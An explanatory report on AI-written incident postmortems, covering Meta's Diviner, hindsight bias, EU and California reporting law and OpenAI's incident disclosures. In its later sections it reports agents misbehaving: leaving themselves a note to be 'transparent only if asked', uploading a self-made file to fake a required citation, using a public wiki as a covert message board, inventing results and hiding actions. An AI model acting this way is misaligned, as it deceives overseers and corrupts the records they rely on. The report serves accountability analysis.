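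Diviner breaks each reviewed incident into parts, including the symptoms, the cause and the evidence that ruled out other explanations. An agent can search by symptoms and find incidents that had different causes. A past case can suggest a possible cause or something to check, but only evidence from the current incident can support a conclusion. Diviner also records whether a query found nothing or failed, so an agent can't treat a timeout as proof that a symptom is absent.

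Diviner tests whether new guidance would have helped in an old incident by replaying the incident with the original alert and saved tool responses, while withholding the postmortem. If the new guidance does better without causing problems elsewhere, the owner of the affected service decides whether to adopt it, and Meta can withdraw it later.

The process has completed more than 100 rounds and proposed about 30 new diagnostic procedures. Procedures that went through an update scored 20% to 40% higher afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues say this does not establish that the updates improve future investigations, because there were few later incidents and their mix may have changed. Engineers using Diviner resolved incidents about 52% faster in teams that had written their own procedures for it, and 0% to 10% faster in other teams. This is consistent with well-maintained lessons being helpful,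 but the teams may have differed in other ways. Diviner identifies the exact cause in only 45% of scored cases, so the human review of conclusions before they enter its memory is essential.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose an automatic version of this control. Their system applies each new lesson temporarily and tries it on three groups of tasks: ones it should help with, ones designed to expose its limits, and ones the agent could already do. It stores the lesson only if

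G ≥ η and F ≤ δ and D ≤ β

G is the average gain on the first group, F is the share of failures on the second, and D is the average damage on the third. The other three symbols are limits set in advance. A lesson such as "restart the service when errors rise" might pass the test on the first group but fail on the second if that group includes errors caused by a full disk. If the lesson helps but is too broad, the system narrows it once and tests it again.

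In the experiments, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful. The method needs tasks that a program can repeat and score, such as browsing websites. A company could not use it on a past outage, which cannot be rerun with a different repair.

### How reliable are human reports?

Human-written postmortems, the alternative to AI-written ones, are often poor. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some of the causes recorded by Microsoft's engineers contained no useful information, even after the researchers had filtered the data. Some entries said only that the problem was temporary. Tran and colleagues note that public incident reports contain what engineers choose to document and their companies are willing to disclose, so even a careful report may omit some causes.

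People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it, and notes that safety experts have long blamed it for investigation reports that teach less than they could. The related outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by its result. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of patient-safety investigations, participants held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse. They rated incidents as fairly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, however bad the outcome was. Hindsight bias could explain those high ratings, but the study did not test for it.

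A company's ticket-booking postmortem might conclude that the engineer should have checked the disk first. The disk may have been one of thirty reasonable things to check, and it seems obvious now because everyone knows it was full. The company would then tell engineers to be more careful instead of adding an alert that would have pointed the engineer to the disk.

When a model reads the finished record, it also reads the outcome. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility. Those models are old, but the bias is easy to test for. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gave groups of doctors the same psychiatric case with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no harm. Researchers could give a model the same log with different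 endings and compare how it describes the earlier decisions.

Direct comparisons of human and AI accounts are rare. Le and colleagues found that Datadog's AI drafts were good at recalling exact events that the logs supported, while human authors were better at explaining the surrounding systems and the next steps. The models had no information about those systems, so later versions may have narrowed the gap. Next steps are the part of a postmortem that changes practice, so a company could learn little from a draft with an excellent timeline but weak next steps.

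An early trial by Google (2024) found that staff wrote summaries of security incidents 51% faster with AI, and the company said that quality also improved. The trial predates current models and concerns summaries, which are usually much simpler than full postmortems. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, by Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, reports a more detailed study of 50 real incidents, in which 18 Google security analysts chose between pairs of summaries written by a person, a model or both together. These choices help to judge clarity, but an analyst may prefer a summary without checking it against the record. Neither study followed the incidents to see which kind of account led to better repairs.

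### Is writing the review how engineers learn?

Even an accurate AI-written postmortem might teach engineers less than one they wrote themselves. To write a postmortem, an engineer has to work out the order of events, notice what doesn't fit and ask colleagues about it. Le and colleagues consider this thinking as important as the finished document, and worry that engineers who accept a draft as final will skip it. Datadog sells a drafting tool, so this concern runs against its commercial interest.

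One argument for AI-written retrospectives is that many engineers won't do the thinking that writing their own would require. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the people who handled an incident have often moved on to the next urgent problem by the time they should write about it. Their tool worked better for incidents of low to medium severity, which are probably the ones most likely to go without a proper review. For these incidents, an organisation may learn more from a mediocre draft that someone corrects in ten minutes than from having no review at all. Zalando had a similar problem with reading postmortems, because no one had time to go through thousands of them by hand.

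Both arguments are plausible, but neither has much evidence. A company could test them by randomly assigning incidents to AI-drafted or human-written reviews. Some months later, it could compare how well the engineers explain each failure and how quickly they diagnose related problems. It would also need to count unfinished reviews, because they are the main drawback of requiring people to write reviews themselves.

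Until someone runs that test, a sensible compromise is for a model to draft the timeline and for engineers to write the causes and next steps. The timeline is the part the model did better in Datadog's comparison, and engineers would still have to think through the causes and next steps, which determine the repair. This saves less time than having the model draft everything, so companies might reserve it for serious incidents.

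Engineers may need that understanding most when agents start handling incidents themselves. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, the founder of a company in this field, to have agents respond to every alert first and call a person only when they are stuck, with the evidence already collected. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. But he predicts that agents will eventually face a failure they can't fix, make it worse by trying, and leave people to make sense of both the original problem and the agents' actions.

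If this forecast comes true, engineers may first learn about an incident from the agents' own account of which repairs they tried and what happened. An engineer who has never had to reconstruct an incident from its records would be less prepared to notice errors in that account.

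## Who answers for an AI-written account of an incident?

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 make companies responsible for reporting serious AI incidents, even if a model writes the report. Neither law mentions AI-written reports. California does regulate AI-written police reports, requiring an officer to sign each one and vouch for its facts. Elsewhere, how much outsiders can check still depends largely on what companies choose to share.

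### What accountability requires

Someone has to vouch for an account, which means saying what they checked, answering questions about it and facing consequences if they were careless. A model can't do this. The Replit agent apologised at length, but it faced no consequences if the apology was wrong, and a new session of the same model might have no record of the incident.

Naming a responsible person helps little if nobody can check what they say, so the company also has to keep the original logs and traces. Someone outside the company needs access to them, because its own staff may prefer a milder version of events. If an AI-written postmortem blamed the ticket-booking site's order service, the engineer who signed it could explain why, and the saved logs could show that the database was read-only. An outside investigator could find that log entry even if the company didn't want to reopen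 the case.

### The EU rules

The EU AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the article on incident reports.

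| Duty | Who or what it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs | High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| Keep automatic logs | High-risk parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |

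Six months is short for a log that may have to support a postmortem. Companies keep postmortems for years, so an engineer or a model could still be learning from one long after the log that could disprove it is deleted. The Act also describes the purposes of the logs without requiring a full trace, so a log could serve those purposes and still lack what an agent read, which investigators often need to find the faulty step.

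According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A reasonable likelihood that the AI system was responsible is enough to require a report, and the provider may send an incomplete one and finish it later. A company can therefore meet the deadline while saying that the cause is unknown, which is often accurate in the first few days.

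The provider must then investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An agent that diagnoses faults by trying one repair after another could easily break this rule.

Article 73 assigns accountability to the provider as an organisation. It does not restrict who or what may draft the report, and it does not require anyone to sign it. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025), which introduced draft guidance and a reporting template, lists accountability as one of the article's aims.

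How much Article 73 requires today is also debatable. It has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. One reading is that no system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody has to report under this article. The opposite reading is that lawmakers meant the article to have some effect, since they left it in place when they postponed the other rules.

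The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the most capable general-purpose models fall under Article 55 instead. Cooley, another law firm, says the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A code of practice sets more precise deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, companies that sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the code. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, so the public may never see them.

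The amendments also gave the AI Office stronger powers over most systems whose supplier built the underlying model. The office can inspect a company's premises, record staff members' explanations, and order the company to keep data and documents. It can appoint independent auditors to help. It can also fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, and the provision makes no exception for answers that a model drafted.

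That fine covers replies to requests. The law is less clear when a company sends an inaccurate incident report on its own initiative. A seriously misleading report might breach the duty to report, but Article 73 sets no standard of accuracy.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

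Most of the definition concerns actual harm, including deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An agent that falsified its own trace to mislead a monitor might meet the definition, though small tests of the technique, like those in the Hugging Face case, might not.

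The report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain-language description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to include the evidence behind the description or identify who wrote it. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

SB 53 separately forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose an executive published a model's summary of an incident without reading it, and the summary wrongly said that the company had contained the danger. The executive may have believed the summary, but a court would still have to decide whether publishing it unread was reasonable, because the law doesn't settle that question.

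### AI-drafted police reports

Some police departments use software that turns recordings from an officer's camera into a draft report. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that California's governor signed a law on such reports, SB 524, on October 10, 2025. The law deals directly with authorship:

- **Disclosure.** Every page must name the AI program and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025).
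- **Signature.** The officer must sign the report and verify that they have read it and that its facts are correct, according to the digital rights group EFF.
- **First draft.** The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, according to a press release from the California Senate.
- **Sources.** The department must also record who created the report and which video or audio the program used.

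The law distinguishes the draft from the signed report. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by AI" and the official report as the final version that the officer signs. The draft does not count as the officer's official statement. A defence lawyer who finds an error in the draft therefore can't treat it as something the officer swore to, but can ask why the officer left it in or removed it before signing.

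The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. Its executive director, Kate Chatfield, argued in the California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". EFF complained more specifically that the drafting software deliberately obscured which parts of a finished report AI had written, making it hard to tell whether an officer was lying about them. Keeping the first draft largely solves this problem, because anyone with both versions can compare them.

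The comparison shows what the officer changed, but not whether either version is true. Suppose a suspect was holding a phone, but the program wrote that the suspect reached for a knife and the officer left the sentence in. Both versions would contain the same error, and only the recording or another witness could reveal it.

SB 524 does not set a limit on errors or require departments to measure them, and there is little public evidence on how accurate these drafts are. The records it creates would make a good test possible. To measure the software's accuracy, a department could draw a random sample of first drafts and have reviewers count the errors by checking each factual claim against the recording. It could then count how many of those errors remained in the signed reports to measure how well officers review the drafts.

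The signature rule would work less well for incidents in computer systems. A police officer was usually at the scene and can remember whether there was a knife, but a manager who signs an account of an agent's work usually saw none of it. The manager's signature means little unless they have checked the log. A version of SB 524 for incident reports would therefore need to make signers state which claims they compared with the record, as well as verify that they read the text.

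### What companies have promised

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure OpenAI published in September 2026 for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI says it will publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, but may take longer if the case is complex or involves other organisations. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take the matter to senior leadership.

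The first six reports included behaviour that could corrupt a later account of a model's work. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one model that left a note for its later self that read, "Be transparent only if asked." Another had solved a question by running code but lacked the web citation that the instructions required, so it uploaded a file to a public site and cited that. Checking that the source existed would not have caught the problem, as with the files that agents invented in download tests.

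The procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI can still withhold cases. Forlini notes that researchers and journalists had reported some incidents before OpenAI did, including one in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI promised the procedure in response to that case. Even so, its reports go to the public, unlike those in the EU system, which go only to regulators.

OpenAI's incident disclosures do not give the public the underlying records. OpenAI said in its announcement that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Even a candid company summary of an incident falls short of that standard unless someone else can see the traces behind it.

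Outside auditors might be able to answer for an AI-written account of an incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The auditors are to monitor "model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to form internal teams for the same purpose by that date and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

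Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dated commitments also don't specify whether an auditor may read agents' traces, choose which incidents to examine or publish its findings. An auditor that received only the company's written accounts could confirm that the company has a reporting process, but not that the reports are faithful.

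### Access for outside investigators

In July 2026, before it joined the Hugging Face inquiry, METR urged companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR said independent researchers should lead those investigations or at least review them closely. It had already documented 44 incidents across several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of them, agents invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

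The Hugging Face attack supports the case for involving outsiders. At least a week passed after the agents' first problematic behaviour before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

METR asks for enough access to investigate what happened and why. To establish what happened, including whether agents deceived people or worked together, investigators would need complete traces or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and see whether they behave the same way in similar situations. To learn why it happened and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause, METR wants to search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of that data, retrain a model and see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation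 could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first report to establish the basic facts.

The Hugging Face inquiry covered much of the first set of questions but little of the second. Its terms excluded earlier incidents in training, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Readers therefore learned a great deal about what the agents did but got no independent judgement on whether OpenAI's changes would prevent a repeat.

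OpenAI also had considerable control over what the investigators published. Under the terms that Redwood Research and METR disclosed, it could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The paraphrasing matters most for claims about motives, because readers can't judge from a paraphrase whether the investigators interpreted the original correctly.

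OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This seriously limits their independence, because investigators who need a company's permission for future inquiries have a reason to be less critical of it.

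The investigators stand by their conclusions and call the exercise "an excellent precedent", with good reason. OpenAI had originally planned only the first of their three visits. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Few companies have let outsiders read so much of their agents' reasoning so soon after an incident.

The precedent provides strong access to records but weak safeguards on who decides the terms. Another company could follow it exactly and still choose the dates, exclude its own conduct and edit the result. The AI Office's auditors would have one advantage, because their access comes from the law rather than the company's goodwill. They would still need the time and expertise to use that access, and their findings go to authorities first.

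### When nobody reads the account

Suppose that in 2028 an agent managing a town's water supply closes the wrong valve, and hundreds of homes lose water for a day. A second model reads the records and writes an account that blames a faulty sensor. A manager at the company that supplied the agent signs the account without reading it, and the company sends it to the authorities.

If the incident counts as serious under the EU AI Act, the supplier had to report and investigate it. The supplier can't pass those duties to either model, because the Act places its duties on people and organisations. The Act also doesn't require the maker of the second model to report this incident merely because its product drafted the account. The supplier might have a contractual claim against that maker, but it would still owe the authorities a proper investigation.

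Whether the supplier carried out an investigation is debatable. Article 73 requires the "necessary investigations", including a risk assessment and corrective action, but doesn't specify how much of this a person must do. The better argument is that the supplier didn't, because an account nobody checked can't support corrective action. In this case, the supplier would replace a working sensor and leave the agent able to close the same valve again. The supplier could argue in response that a capable model had read more of the record than any employee would have.

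The manager's personal liability is less certain. A California police officer who signed an AI-drafted report without reading it would have made a false verification. But Article 73 requires no signature, so the manager's liability would depend on national law, the employment contract and the wording above the signature line on the company's form.

Legal questions aside, the manager is responsible for misleading readers, because signing the account implied that someone had checked it. That would be true even if the account were right. But it would be unfair to blame only the manager if the company sent them dozens of long reports a week and expected a signature on each. Senior staff who set up a review that nobody could carry out share the blame, and a rule that punished only the signer would give them little reason to change it.

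Requiring the manager to read the account would help less than it seems, since reviewers often accept wrong answers that look well reasoned. On a more useful form, the signer would list which claims they had compared with the original record and which they had not. In this case, the manager could have compared the stated cause with the valve's log, which would have contained the agent's command to close the valve.
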